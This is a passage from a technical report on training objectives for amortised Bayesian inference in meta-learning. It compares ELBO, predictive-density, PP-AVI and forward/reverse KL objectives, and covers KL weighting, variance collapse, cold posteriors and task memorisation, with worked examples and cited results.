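In the formulas below, $D_c=(X_c,Y_c)$ is the context set, $(X_t,Y_t)$ is the target set and $D$ is the two combined. The posterior predictive $q(Y_t\mid X_t,D_c)$ uses the encoder's output $q_\phi(w\mid D_c)$ in place of the exact posterior.

### What each objective minimises

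The most obvious choice is the ELBO of the context set, averaged over $J$ tasks:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{ELBO}}=\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathrm{ELBO}(D_c),$$

where each term uses the data of task $j$. Each task's ELBO equals $\log p(Y_c\mid X_c)$ minus the KL divergence from $q$ to the exact posterior. With unlimited tasks, the average of $\log p(Y_c\mid X_c)$ is a constant minus the KL divergence between the true distribution of labels, $p^*$, and the model's. Maximising the averaged ELBO therefore minimises

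$$\mathbb E\,\mathrm{KL}\left[q_\phi(w\mid D_c)\,\|\,p(w\mid D_c)\right]+\mathbb E\,\mathrm{KL}\left[p^*(Y_c\mid X_c)\,\|\,p(Y_c\mid X_c)\right].$$

The first term concerns the accuracy of the posterior, and the second concerns the faithfulness of the prior. The second term is constant if the designer fixes the prior and the noise level. Predictions should be good when both terms are zero, but Rochussen and Fortuin leave the analysis to future work.

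VERSA uses the log predictive density of the target set:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}=\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}\log q(Y_t\mid X_t,D_c).$$

With unlimited tasks this minimises $\mathbb E\,\mathrm{KL}[p^*(Y_t\mid X_t,D_c)\,\|\,q(Y_t\mid X_t,D_c)]$, which is the third aim alone. It includes no prior over the weights. Even so, Gordon and colleagues note that the best solution is the exact posterior if $q$ is flexible enough and the weights are identifiable, meaning that different weights always give different predictions. The weights of neural networks are not identifiable, and neither are those in the earlier two-weight example when both inputs are always equal. Predictions in that example depend only on $w_1+w_2$, so a distribution with no uncertainty about $w_1-w_2$ could score as well as the exact posterior.

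The original neural process, a related model that the report returns to later, used a third objective:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{NP}}=\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big(\mathbb E_{q_\phi(w\mid D)}\left[\log p(Y_t\mid X_t,w)\right]-\mathrm{KL}\left[q_\phi(w\mid D)\,\|\,p(w\mid D_c)\right]\Big).$$

During training, the encoder reads the target labels as well as the context set $D_c$, and the KL term penalises any information the labels add to the posterior given $D_c$. In the limit, the objective minimises the error of the exact posterior's predictions plus the KL divergence from $q_\phi(w\mid D)$ to $p(w\mid D)$, where $D$ contains both the context and target data. This would serve the first and third aims, but the KL term requires $p(w\mid D_c)$, which is intractable. Implementations substitute the encoder's own $q_\phi(w\mid D_c)$, and the guarantee then holds only if the encoder is already exact.

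By Jensen's inequality, the substituted version never exceeds $\log q(Y_t\mid X_t,D_c)$, so in practice it is a lower bound on VERSA's objective. It does not depend on the prior unless the encoder has the prior built in, as the amortised linear layer does.

Rochussen and Fortuin propose the sum of the first two objectives, which they call posterior-predictive amortised variational inference, or PP-AVI:

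$$\mathcal L_{\text{PP-AVI}}=\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}+\mathcal L_{\text{ELBO}}.$$

It minimises the sum of all three KL divergences. In the one-weight example, the two parts add up to the log evidence when the posterior is exact. The first point, $(1,\,0.8)$, is the context set and the second, $(2,\,2.2)$, is the target set. The ELBO of the first point is $-1.287$ and the log predictive density of the second is $-1.346$. They sum to $-2.633$, the log evidence of both points together.

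| Objective | Aims it serves with unlimited tasks | Outcome for a posterior over all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged ELBO | Accurate posterior, faithful prior | Sometimes stuck near the initial prior's behaviour |
| Log predictive density | Good predictions | Bad fits or numerical failure |
| Neural-process bound | Accurate posterior and good predictions, if its prior term were exact | Not tried |
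| PP-AVI | All three | Trained best |

### Which objectives train well

The last column describes what Rochussen and Fortuin found with the amortised linear layer. They started the prior at a standard Gaussian. When the tasks were step functions or sawtooth waves, the averaged ELBO could not move the system away from the kind of function this prior produces. Training on the log predictive density alone either modelled the data very poorly or crashed. They did not try the neural-process bound, because it needs two posteriors per task and computing the posterior already takes the most computation. They also cite earlier evidence that models trained with this bound predict suboptimally.

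The proposed explanation for why the sum works is that the two objectives share their best solutions but not their poorer local optima, so adding them removes many of the places where training gets stuck. This is a conjecture based on training runs with one architecture.

For VERSA, the log predictive density works well on its own. Gordon and colleagues trained the same encoder with each objective, and also optimised the ELBO separately for each Omniglot task. The table gives the negative log-likelihood on held-out images (lower is better).

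| Classes, examples per class | Encoder, ELBO | Separate optimisation, ELBO | Encoder, log predictive density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 5 and 1 | 0.179 | 0.144 | 0.010 |
| Omniglot, 5 and 5 | 0.137 | 0.025 | 0.007 |
| Omniglot, 20 and 1 | 0.456 | 0.393 | 0.079 |
| Omniglot, 20 and 5 | 0.253 | 0.078 | 0.031 |
| miniImageNet, 5 and 1 | 1.328 | – | 1.183 |
| miniImageNet, 5 and 5 | 1.165 | – | 0.859 |

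On the last of these tasks, accuracy was 55.7 per cent with the ELBO and 67.4 per cent with the log predictive density. Gordon and colleagues attribute the difference to variational inference's tendency to underfit small datasets, which the encoder makes worse. The middle column helps to separate these two causes. With five examples per class, separate optimisation closes about 80 to 85 per cent of the gap between the two encoders, so most of the ELBO's deficit there seems to be an amortisation gap. With one example per class, it closes only about a fifth of the gap, so the objective itself is the more likely cause.

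Unlike the ELBO, VERSA's objective scores held-out examples instead of the ones given to the encoder, and it has no KL penalty. The comparison does not show which of these two differences matters. The result also does not contradict the failures with the amortised linear layer, because VERSA infers only a linear classifier, whose posterior has none of the peaks that interchangeable hidden units create.

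### Why log density rewards calibration

Forecasting the true distribution of the outcome gives the highest expected log density. Any other forecast falls short by exactly its KL divergence from the true distribution, so overconfidence and underconfidence both lower the expected log density.

In the one-weight example, the weight has a standard deviation of 0.447 after the first point. The correct predictive distribution at an input of 2 has mean 1.28 and variance $4\times0.2+0.25=1.05$. An encoder that gets the mean right but outputs a standard deviation of 0.1 has a predictive variance of 0.29 and loses 0.67 nats per label on average. If it instead leaves the standard deviation at the prior's value of 1, it loses 0.32 nats. Squared error on the mean prediction would be the same in all three cases.

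The incentive applies to the predictions, not to the distribution over weights. A softmax classifier can represent uncertainty in its output probabilities with a single weight setting, so its predictions can be calibrated even if the weight distribution has shrunk to a point.

The objective is also limited because its expectation covers only the tasks in meta-training, so nothing in training corrects the encoder's output on other kinds of task. Even within meta-training, a type of task that makes up one per cent of the total gets only one per cent of the weight in the average, so an encoder can be badly calibrated on it with little effect on the objective.

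### Estimating the log predictive density from samples

For a neural network, training has to estimate the predictive density from $K$ sampled weight settings:

$$\log q(Y_t\mid X_t,D_c)\approx\log\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(Y_t\mid X_t,w^{(k)}),\qquad w^{(k)}\sim q_\phi(w\mid D_c).$$

The average inside the logarithm is an unbiased estimate, but taking the logarithm biases the result downwards. The logarithm is concave, so an underestimate lowers the result more than an equally large overestimate raises it.

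With one sample, the estimate for the second point of the one-weight example averages $-3.52$, but the true value is $-1.35$. The bias falls to roughly 0.09 nats with eight samples and 0.02 with 32. The bias grows with the number of target examples, because the joint likelihood of many labels varies more between samples.

This bias affects the uncertainty because a single-sample estimate equals, on average, the mean of the individual log-likelihoods, and using that mean encouraged overconfident weights in Xiao and colleagues' single-image method. Rochussen and Fortuin therefore used between 8 and 32 samples. More samples would reduce the bias further but take longer to compute. They also computed the sum in log space, subtracting the largest log-likelihood before exponentiating, because the likelihood of a large target set can be too small for a computer to represent.

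They tried avoiding the bias by using the mean log-likelihood on purpose in place of the log predictive density. One sample then gives a correct estimate, but of a different objective, which equals PP-AVI minus

$$\mathrm{KL}\left[q(w\mid D_c)\,\|\,q(w\mid D)\right],$$

where $q(w\mid D)$ is the encoder's posterior after a Bayesian update on the target labels. In the one-weight example this penalty is 2.17 nats, exactly the bias of the one-sample estimate. It charges the encoder for being uncertain about something that the target labels would settle, although it has not seen them. In preliminary experiments this version gave reasonable predictions and priors, but never quite matched PP-AVI.

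### Forward and reverse KL

The ELBO minimises $\mathrm{KL}[q_\phi(w\mid D)\,\|\,p(w\mid D)]$, known as the **reverse KL**. Swapping the arguments gives the **forward KL**, $\mathrm{KL}[p(w\mid D)\,\|\,q_\phi(w\mid D)]$, which averages over the exact posterior instead of over $q$. Sampling from the exact posterior is normally the hard part, but amortisation offers a way round it:

$$\mathbb E_{D}\,\mathrm{KL}\left[p(w\mid D)\,\|\,q_\phi(w\mid D)\right]=\mathbb E_{w\sim p(w)}\,\mathbb E_{D\sim p(D\mid w)}\left[-\log q_\phi(w\mid D)\right]+\text{const}.$$

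Drawing a dataset and then weights from its posterior gives pairs with the same distribution as drawing weights from the prior and then a dataset from those weights. Training therefore consists of sampling weights from the prior, simulating labels with them, and adjusting the encoder to give those weights a high density. This doesn't require evaluating the likelihood, so the approach is standard for scientific simulators whose likelihood is unavailable.

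Forward KL requires every training dataset to come with the weights that generated it, which real datasets don't have. Reverse KL needs only a likelihood that we can compute, which a predictor supplies, so it can train on datasets from any source.

The two directions of KL also err differently when $q$ cannot match the posterior. In the two-weight example, the exact predictions had a standard deviation of 0.22 at the familiar input and 1.41 at the unfamiliar one. The mean-field Gaussian fitted by reverse KL gave 0.31 at both. The best mean-field Gaussian under forward KL matches each weight's true variance but omits the correlation between the weights, which gives 1.01 at both inputs. This is closer to the exact value at the unfamiliar input, but samples from this Gaussian no longer fit the training data.

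### How the two directions compare in practice

*Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation*, by Mittal and colleagues, reports the most direct comparison. The tasks were to infer the mean of a Gaussian, the cluster centres of a Gaussian mixture, and the weights of linear and nonlinear predictors for regression and classification. The main nonlinear predictor had one hidden layer of 32 ReLU units.

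Each model had a standard normal prior, and each dataset had 64 to 128 examples. For the nonlinear models, training ran for 100,000 steps with 128 new datasets per step. The encoder was a recurrent network, a DeepSets network that averages over examples, or a transformer without position information. Its output was a diagonal Gaussian or a normalising flow.

The table shows results for the transformer on new datasets of the kind used in training. The classification row gives the percentage of correct answers, and the other rows give squared error.

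| Problem | Draws from the prior | Gaussian, forward | Gaussian, reverse | Flow, forward | Flow, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cluster centres, 5 dimensions | 5.00 | 2.50 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Linear regression, 100 inputs | 202.6 | 45.9 | 28.7 | 43.3 | 29.4 |
| Nonlinear regression, 1 input | 65.94 | 49.68 | 0.42 | 16.11 | 0.39 |
| Nonlinear regression, 25 inputs | 831.6 | 680.9 | 102.3 | 539.3 | 102.6 |
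| Nonlinear classification, 2 inputs | 50.3% | 59.6% | 92.6% | 77.3% | 93.6% |

For nonlinear regression with one input, training with reverse KL gave an error close to the 0.36 obtained by fitting each dataset separately with gradient descent. The Gaussian trained with forward KL was not much better than random weights. Using a flow instead of a Gaussian reduced the forward-KL error by two thirds but hardly changed the reverse-KL result.

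The encoder's architecture also affected the error. In linear regression with reverse KL and a Gaussian approximate posterior, the error was 28.7 for the transformer, 60.2 for the recurrent network and 62.8 for DeepSets. The recurrent network often beat DeepSets, although its output can depend on the order of the examples. Mittal and colleagues suspect that fixed pooling limits DeepSets.

These errors partly reflect how they were calculated. Mittal and colleagues drew 25 weight settings per dataset, scored each one separately and averaged the scores. The average squared error of single draws equals the squared error of their mean prediction plus the variance of their predictions, so this measure penalises any spread in the predictions, including spread that the exact posterior would have.

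*In-Context Parametric Inference* (Mittal, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, removes this objection by scoring the combined prediction. In linear regression with 100 inputs and a Gaussian posterior, forward KL then did slightly better than reverse KL (25.5 against 28.5, where lower is better). In nonlinear regression with 25 inputs, it remained far worse (276.2 against 101.8). Forward KL's weakness in the linear case therefore came mostly from the spread of its predictions, but in the nonlinear case even its average prediction was poor.

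The follow-up also trained encoders to output a single weight setting. In the nonlinear regression problem, the encoder trained to find the most probable weights scored 96.9, slightly better than the reverse-KL Gaussian. Mittal and colleagues conclude that single estimates generally did better than amortised posteriors. As with VERSA and prototypical networks, the reason to use a distribution has to be its uncertainty estimates, and squared error and accuracy do not measure whether those estimates are calibrated.

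#### Interchangeable hidden units as an explanation

Mittal and colleagues suggest that forward KL fails so badly on neural networks because it averages over the posterior's peaks. Interchangeable hidden units would make this averaging especially harmful, though the researchers did not test the role of these units directly.

A predictor with two hidden units shows the mechanism. Let

$$\hat y=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2x),$$

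and suppose that plentiful data follow $y=|x|$. Only two settings fit, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, and they differ only in which unit does which job. Averaged over both, each weight has mean 0 and variance 1. The best forward-KL mean-field Gaussian is therefore almost identical to the standard normal prior, however much data the encoder has read. Half of its samples give both weights the same sign, and the predictor then outputs zero for all positive inputs or all negative ones.

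When two weight settings give the same function, reverse KL lets the Gaussian fit just one of them. Leaving out the other adds $\ln2=0.69$ nats to the divergence but doesn't change the predictions. A predictor with 32 hidden units can have vastly more equivalent settings. Forward KL over the weights centres the Gaussian on the exact posterior mean, which by symmetry is the same for every hidden unit, so the Gaussian can't give the units different roles. Maximising the log predictive density also minimises a forward KL, but it avoids this problem because it compares distributions over labels, which are the same for all equivalent settings.

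The mixture experiment gives some support to this account, since cluster centres are interchangeable in the same way. Forward KL did poorly with a Gaussian (2.50) and much better with a flow (0.62). Samples from the forward-KL flow switched between the two labellings of the clusters, while reverse KL kept to one. The forward-KL samples were also closer to those from a long Markov chain Monte Carlo run, with a squared distance of 1.20 against 3.00 for reverse KL, even though reverse KL predicted better.

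In the follow-up, Mittal and colleagues trained a diffusion model on simulated weights. A diffusion model can represent many peaks, but its error in nonlinear regression was 300.4, worse than the forward-KL Gaussian's. The many equivalent peaks created by reordering hidden units may be too hard to learn, even for a model that can represent them. A cleaner test would sort the hidden units of every simulated network into a standard order before training. If their interchangeability is the cause, forward KL should then improve sharply.

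### Misspecified and real data

The simulated tests assume that the predictor could have generated the data. Mittal and colleagues also tested encoders on data from a different process. These tests used one input and a transformer that output a Gaussian. In the table, "retrained" means that the encoder was trained with reverse KL on datasets from the process that generated the test data. Forward KL cannot be used for this retraining because those datasets have no matching weights.

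| Assumed predictor | Test data | Forward | Reverse | Reverse, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Small tanh networks | 2.216 | 1.892 | 1.226 |
| Small tanh network | Smooth random curves | 14.733 | 0.155 | 0.066 |

The forward-KL encoder in the second row already had an error of about 31 on data from its own predictor, so its large error under misspecification can't be attributed to misspecification alone. The linear case is the fairer comparison. In that case, the choice of training data mattered more than the direction of the KL, and retraining brought the error close to the 1.213 obtained by fitting each dataset separately.

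Retraining on the wrong source made results worse. When the linear predictor's encoder was trained on smooth random curves and tested on the tanh networks, its error was 4.31. The DeepSets encoder's error averaged about 3,964 over repeated runs, with a standard deviation larger than the mean. Being able to train on any datasets helps only if they resemble the ones the system will be used on.

Mittal and colleagues then applied encoders trained only on simulated data to nine regression and thirteen classification datasets from OpenML, a public collection. With the transformer and a Gaussian, the error for nonlinear regression was 111.1 under forward KL and 8.2 under reverse KL. For linear regression, the error was 9.4 under forward KL and 7.3 under reverse KL. Nonlinear classification accuracy was 60.4 per cent under forward KL and 71.3 per cent under reverse KL.

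Reverse KL was better each time, but the regression errors are still very large. The labels were scaled to a standard deviation of 1, so always predicting their average would give an error of about 1.

The inferred weights were more useful as a starting point for ordinary training, which converged much faster from them than from weights drawn from the prior. They had no such advantage over Xavier initialisation, a standard way of scaling random initial weights. Mittal and colleagues consider that comparison unfair because Xavier initialisation amounts to a different prior, but a developer who only wants training to converge quickly can use it instead.

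### Which objective to use

- **A posterior over all layers:** start with PP-AVI and at least eight weight samples per task. If the estimated log predictive density rises noticeably with 32 samples, eight are too few.
- **An uncertain last layer, where only predictions matter:** use the log predictive density alone, and check the weight variances during training, since nothing penalises their collapse.
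- **Datasets too small to split into context and target sets:** use the averaged ELBO, and try several starting points for the prior if it is learned.
- **A simulator whose parameters each have a distinct role:** consider forward KL, preferably with a flow or another flexible posterior.
- **A predictor with hidden units, or real datasets without known weights:** use reverse KL, which the ELBO and PP-AVI already contain.

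## Setting the strength of the KL penalty

The ELBO subtracts the KL penalty in full, but many systems multiply it by a factor $\beta$:

$$\mathbb E_{q}\left[\log p(D\mid w)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[q(w\mid D)\,\|\,p(w)\right].$$

The weight distribution can shrink to a point when $\beta=0$, but if $\beta$ is too large, the encoder minimises its loss by returning the prior regardless of the context set. Both failures show up in quantities that are easy to log.

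### Variance collapse

VERSA has no KL penalty. Its only safeguard against overconfidence is the log predictive density, which training has to estimate from a few samples.

In the one-weight example, the exact posterior after the first data point has mean 0.64 and standard deviation 0.447. The table shows the scores of this posterior and of a point mass at 0.64 for predicting a target label at input 2, averaged over the possible labels.

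| Weight distribution | Exact log predictive density | Average one-sample estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | −1.44 | −3.93 |
| Single point | −2.33 | −2.33 |

The posterior beats the point estimate on the exact score but does 1.6 nats worse on the one-sample estimate. With one draw, any spread in the weights only adds to the expected squared error, so training removes the spread.

In *Meta-Learning with Shared Amortized Variational Inference*, Iakovleva, Verbeek and Alahari (2020) found this collapse in VERSA. They retrained it on miniImageNet and checked the largest variance of any classifier weight every 250 steps. According to the paper's supplement, this variance first fell below 0.001 at step 4,000 with five examples per class and at step 3,000 with one. By then, VERSA was close to an ordinary network that outputs one classifier per task.

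They also repeated the test in which Gordon and colleagues had recovered a known Gaussian posterior, but varied the number of samples used in training. VERSA's objective severely underestimated the posterior variance with few samples and came close to the true value only with many more.

### SAMOVAR

Iakovleva and colleagues' remedy, SAMOVAR (shared amortised variational inference), keeps VERSA's architecture and changes the training:

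1. The encoder reads the context set and outputs $q(w\mid D_c)$, which serves as the prior for the task.
2. The same encoder reads the context and target sets together and outputs $q(w\mid D)$, which serves as the posterior.
3. Weights sampled from $q(w\mid D)$ predict the target labels.
4. The objective is the log-likelihood of those labels minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}[q(w\mid D)\,\|\,q(w\mid D_c)]$.

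Only the first output is available at test time because there are no target labels. With $\beta=1$, the objective is the neural-process bound from the previous section. If $q(w\mid D)$ is the correct Bayesian update of $q(w\mid D_c)$, the bound equals the log predictive density, and a single sample estimates it without bias.

The KL term heavily penalises a collapsed prior. In the one-weight example, the KL of the two-point posterior from the correct one-point posterior is 0.64 nats, but it would rise to 32 nats if the encoder shrank the one-point standard deviation from 0.447 to 0.05. The encoder could avoid this penalty by collapsing both distributions to the same point, but then the target labels would have no effect on its output. Iakovleva and colleagues accept that this is possible in theory and say they don't see it in practice.

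In the synthetic test, this objective recovered the true variance very well even with one sample. That test used separate parameters for the two distributions, so the bound alone was enough to prevent the collapse. Sharing the network affected accuracy on miniImageNet, shown here as percentages for five-class tasks.

| Training method | Five examples per class | One example per class |
|---|---|---|
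| VERSA, retrained | 68.0 | 52.5 |
| SAMOVAR, one shared network | 69.8 | 52.4 |
| SAMOVAR, two separate networks | 66.6 | 50.8 |

The two separate networks had the same total number of parameters as the shared one, so each was smaller. They did worse than VERSA, so preventing collapse didn't by itself improve accuracy. Sampling classifiers at test time also added little. With a stronger version of SAMOVAR, averaging 10,000 sampled classifiers beat the mean classifier by about 0.1 points with five examples per class and 0.4 with one. Iakovleva and colleagues report no calibration results, so the evidence for the recovered variance comes from the synthetic test.

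#### A weight that works in the opposite direction

In the ELBO, a larger $\beta$ pulls the posterior towards a fixed prior, which usually widens it. In SAMOVAR, the penalty compares two encoder outputs, and a larger $\beta$ tends to narrow the distribution used at test time. A very large $\beta$ forces the two outputs to be equal. The objective then reduces to the average log-likelihood of single draws, the quantity that favoured a point in the first table.

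For the one-weight example with one target input at 2, and with $q(w\mid D)$ free to take its best form, the optimal variance of $q(w\mid D_c)$ is

$$0.2+0.0625\,(1-\beta).$$

The variance falls as $\beta$ rises, from 0.259 at $\beta=0.0586$ to the exact value of 0.2 at $\beta=1$ and zero at $\beta=4.2$. Raising $\beta$ to fix a collapsing variance in such a system therefore makes the collapse worse.

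SAMOVAR used $\beta=0.0586$ with VERSA's feature extractor and five examples per class. This value comes from a rule of thumb in the supplement, $\beta=K/(Nd)$, where $K$ is the number of target images, $N$ the number of classes and $d$ the number of features. With 75 target images, five classes and 256 features, the rule gives $75/1280=0.0586$. Since $Nd$ is the number of classifier weights, the rule amounts to subtracting the average KL per weight from the average log-likelihood per label. That puts the two terms on similar scales, but the rule has no Bayesian justification. Accuracy wasn't very sensitive to $\beta$. With five examples per class, any value from 0.83 to 2 times the best one gave accuracy within 1 per cent of the maximum.

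### Collapse to the prior

In a five-class task with 10 labelled examples, uniform guessing has a loss of $\ln5=1.61$ nats per label and perfect prediction has zero loss, so learning from the examples can gain at most 16.1 nats over guessing. Suppose the predictor has 10,000 uncertain weights with a standard normal prior, and fitting the data gives each weight a KL divergence of 0.05 nats from that prior. This is a small change, equivalent to shifting a weight's mean by 0.32 or narrowing its standard deviation from 1 to 0.79, but the total KL penalty is 500 nats. At $\beta=1$, an encoder that learns nothing and returns the prior therefore gets a far better ELBO.

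The precise limit is slightly looser than 16 nats. The prior itself is always available at a KL of zero, so the best $q$ must have an ELBO at least as high as the prior's. It follows that

$$\mathrm{KL}[q^*\,\|\,p]\;\le\;\mathbb E_{q^*}\left[\log p(D\mid w)\right]-\mathbb E_{p}\left[\log p(D\mid w)\right].$$

The right-hand side is the gain over weights drawn from the prior. Those weights can make confident but wrong predictions, and so do worse than uniform guessing. If their average loss is 3 nats per label, the limit is 30 nats, still far below 500. The limit grows with the number of examples but not with the number of weights, so the danger arises when a small context set is combined with a large predictor.

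Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, turned this kind of argument into a theorem about mean-field inference with a standard normal prior. They assume Gaussian noise and an odd activation function such as tanh, so flipping the sign of the input flips the sign of the output. For any fixed dataset and any depth, the predictions of even the best mean-field posterior converge to those of the prior as the network gets wider, while the exact posterior continues to fit the data.

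The proof has two main parts. First, moving the average prediction away from the prior's takes more KL in a wider network. With one hidden layer of $M$ units, one input and no output bias, the proof's bound implies that an average prediction of 1 at $x=1$ requires at least $1.06\sqrt M$ nats, which is 10.6 nats for 100 hidden units and 106 for 10,000. Second, the gain in log-likelihood available from the data stays below a constant however wide the network is. Beyond some width, the KL required to move the prediction that far therefore exceeds the possible gain in log-likelihood.

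In an experiment with two data points labelled −1 and 1, the average prediction of networks with more than about 1,000 hidden units stayed within roughly 0.01 of zero, the prior's average. On two real regression datasets, the test error of tanh networks rose with width. The theorem doesn't extend to ReLU networks, and Coker and colleagues construct a dataset that a very wide ReLU network does fit, but wider ReLU networks still tended to fit worse in their experiments. They also warn that their bounds are too loose to be useful at the widths people usually train.

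The theorem concerns the optimum, so it also applies to an encoder that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every weight and trains on the ELBO with this prior. Better training would only bring that encoder's posterior closer to the prior. The theorem does not apply to the amortised linear layer, because its posterior is not mean-field, or to a learned prior, because the proof assumes a standard normal one.

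### Annealing the penalty

An encoder can also get stuck at the prior even when a better solution exists. Early in training, its weight samples are useless, so the quickest way to improve the objective is to reduce the KL. KL annealing starts with $\beta$ near 0 so that the encoder first learns to use the data, then gradually raises $\beta$ to 1. Cyclical annealing repeats this increase several times.

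*Meta Cyclical Annealing Schedule* (Hayashi and Suzuki, 2020) applies the cyclical schedule to meta-training. Each sampled task gets its own place in the cycle, so every task trains under several values of $\beta$. Hayashi and Suzuki were mainly concerned with variance collapse in VERSA and neural processes, and they found that a fixed $\beta$ didn't work well. Because their KL term was hard to compute, one version replaces it with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two distributions through the similarity of their samples.

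They plotted the latent variables for fifty Omniglot tasks in two dimensions. The distribution for each class tended towards a single point without annealing, but looked close to Gaussian with it. With annealing, their neural process reached 77.4 per cent accuracy on five-class miniImageNet tasks with one example per class, against a published 53.4 per cent for VERSA. However, they didn't report the same neural process's accuracy without annealing, so we don't know how much of the gain came from the schedule. Like Iakovleva and colleagues, they did not measure calibration.

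Annealing changes the course of training, but once $\beta$ returns to 1 and stays there, the best solution is the same as if it had always been 1. If the best solution for the 10,000-weight predictor above is to return the prior, annealing can only delay the collapse. The KL will rise while $\beta$ is small and fall back towards zero afterwards. The remedies are to make fewer weights uncertain, to use a prior closer to the solutions, or to accept a final $\beta$ below 1.

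### What a weight other than 1 does to the posterior

With $\beta=1$ and a flexible enough $q$, the ELBO is highest at the exact posterior. With any other value, the optimum is a *tempered* posterior,

$$q(w)\;\propto\;p(D\mid w)^{1/\beta}\,p(w).$$

Setting $\beta=0.1$ raises the likelihood to the tenth power, as if every example had occurred ten times. A *cold* posterior with temperature $T=0.1$ raises both the likelihood and the prior to the tenth power. The two are easy to confuse, but they differ even in the one-weight example.

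| Version | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Tempered, $\beta=10$ | 0.693 | 0.577 |
| Exact posterior | 0.990 | 0.218 |
| Tempered, $\beta=0.1$ | 1.035 | 0.071 |
| Cold, $T=0.1$ | 0.990 | 0.069 |

Tempering a posterior changes its mean as well as its width. For Gaussian posteriors, cooling changes only the width, so Odgers and colleagues prefer it. They show cases where cooling the mean-field posterior by the right amount recovers the exact predictions, and note that a temperature above 1 may suit unfamiliar inputs better. In the earlier two-weight example, the mean-field posterior matches the exact uncertainty with $T=0.51$ at the familiar input and $T=21$ at the unfamiliar one.

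Zhang (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, shows that tempered posteriors correspond to exact posteriors under other combinations of likelihood and prior, so tuning the temperature amounts to choosing among models. In the one-weight example, $\beta=0.1$ gives the posterior that would be correct if the label noise had variance 0.025 instead of 0.25. If the predictor still adds noise of variance 0.25 to its predictions, its noise level will not match the one implied by the weight posterior.

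Rochussen and Fortuin used a factor of 0.1 once, when training on step functions. They applied it to both the KL penalty and the log predictive density of the target set, leaving only the expected log-likelihood of the context set at full strength, so the change also reduced the influence of the target labels tenfold. It produced "slightly nicer-looking" samples from the learned prior, and they suspect that a network of finite width can't represent the jumps exactly. They judged this workaround by eye on one dataset, so it gives no reason to start from 0.1 elsewhere.

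### Cold posteriors

Much of the case for small $\beta$ comes from *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020). Using careful Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling instead of a variational approximation, the paper found that the ordinary posterior ($T=1$) of popular deep networks predicted worse than a single network trained by stochastic gradient descent. Cooling the posterior well below $T=1$ improved the predictions considerably, for example with the image classifier ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. If the model were right, the posterior at $T=1$ would be the best available, so this "cold posterior effect" meant that something in the model or the sampling was wrong.

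*Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Adlam, Snoek and Smith, 2020) attributes much of the cold posterior effect to assumptions about label noise. Benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 have very clean labels, yet common priors imply that a second annotator would often disagree with the first. Cooling partly corrects this by making each label count for more. The paper shows that for Gaussian process regression, every temperature corresponds to an exact posterior under a modified prior, but classification has no such direct equivalence.

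According to Zhang, the effect occurs only when the posterior underfits, so a wrong prior or likelihood is not enough to produce it. This fits the result on wide mean-field networks, and Coker and colleagues suggest that reducing the KL weight may work by undoing the excessive regularisation they describe.

*Priors Matter* (2025) reports that the effect also occurs outside image classification, in deep Q-learning, where a network learns the value of actions by trial and error. Across five temperatures on the MinAtar games, performance tended to be better at lower temperatures. The cause is still disputed. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) cites work arguing that the effect depends on the architecture and that data augmentation, another proposed cause, doesn't explain it in every model.

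If lowering $\beta$ improves an encoder's held-out predictions, the posterior at $\beta=1$ was probably underfitting because it was too close to the prior, and it is worth looking for the reason before settling on the lower value. Cooling also deliberately understates the uncertainty implied by the assumed model. This may not harm accuracy on familiar data, but it may harm predictions on unfamiliar data, where the width of the posterior matters most.

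### Memorising the meta-training tasks

An encoder can ignore the context set because the model can predict the targets without it, a cause unrelated to the encoder's prior. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019) call this memorisation in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*. It happens when the target input alone identifies its meta-training task, so that one fixed function solves all the tasks.

Their main example is predicting how far an object has turned from its reference position. Each object is a task, and nobody can know a new object's reference position without labelled examples. But with only 50 objects in meta-training, a network can recognise each one from its image and memorise its reference position. It then does very well in meta-training but fails on the 15 test objects.

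Yin and colleagues' remedy is also a KL penalty, but it applies to shared weights that take no part in adapting to the context set. They give these weights a Gaussian distribution and penalise its KL divergence from a standard normal. Storing 50 reference positions in these weights increases the penalty, while reading them from the context set does not. The table gives the mean squared error on new objects. The conditional neural process summarises the context set in a vector that the predictor receives as an extra input.

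| Method | Without a penalty | With the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional neural process | 8.48 | 2.89 |
| MAML | 5.39 | 2.26 |

Regularising *all* the weights of the neural process helped much less. Weight decay brought the error to 6.86, and Bayes by Backprop to 7.73. A stronger KL penalty on the task's own weights would be counterproductive, because it penalises the use of information from the context set more heavily.

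Classification usually avoids the problem by accident, because most few-shot benchmarks assign class numbers at random in each task, so an image alone can't determine its label. When Yin and colleagues gave each Omniglot character a fixed number, MAML's accuracy on 20-class tasks with one example per class was 7.8 per cent, and the penalty raised it to 83.3 per cent. Shuffling the labels is the simplest protection where it is possible. A prescription system can't shuffle which drug treats which symptom, so it needs the penalty or data from many more patients.

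An encoder that reads the test input deserves particular suspicion, because it has a second route by which to recognise the task.

### Whether the penalty produces calibration

A KL penalty is neither sufficient nor necessary for calibrated predictions. Even at $\beta=1$, the result depends on the prior, the likelihood and the form of $q$. The mean-field posterior in the two-weight example maximises the ELBO but is still too uncertain at one input and far too confident at the other. The penalty isn't necessary because a softmax classifier can be calibrated even with collapsed weights. However, the collapse removes the disagreement between sampled predictors, which is meant to show uncertainty about the right weights.

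The KL penalty is better understood as a way to keep the weight distribution between two useless extremes. We have to use held-out tasks to find where between them it should lie.

### A tuning procedure

Log the following every few hundred steps, on meta-training tasks and on a fixed set of held-out tasks:

- the KL per task in nats, beside the gain in log-likelihood over weights drawn from the prior;
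- the median and largest weight variance, each divided by the prior's variance;
- the standard deviation of the predictor's outputs across sampled weights;
- the log predictive density of the target labels, using at least 32 samples;
- the same density after replacing each context set with one from another task.

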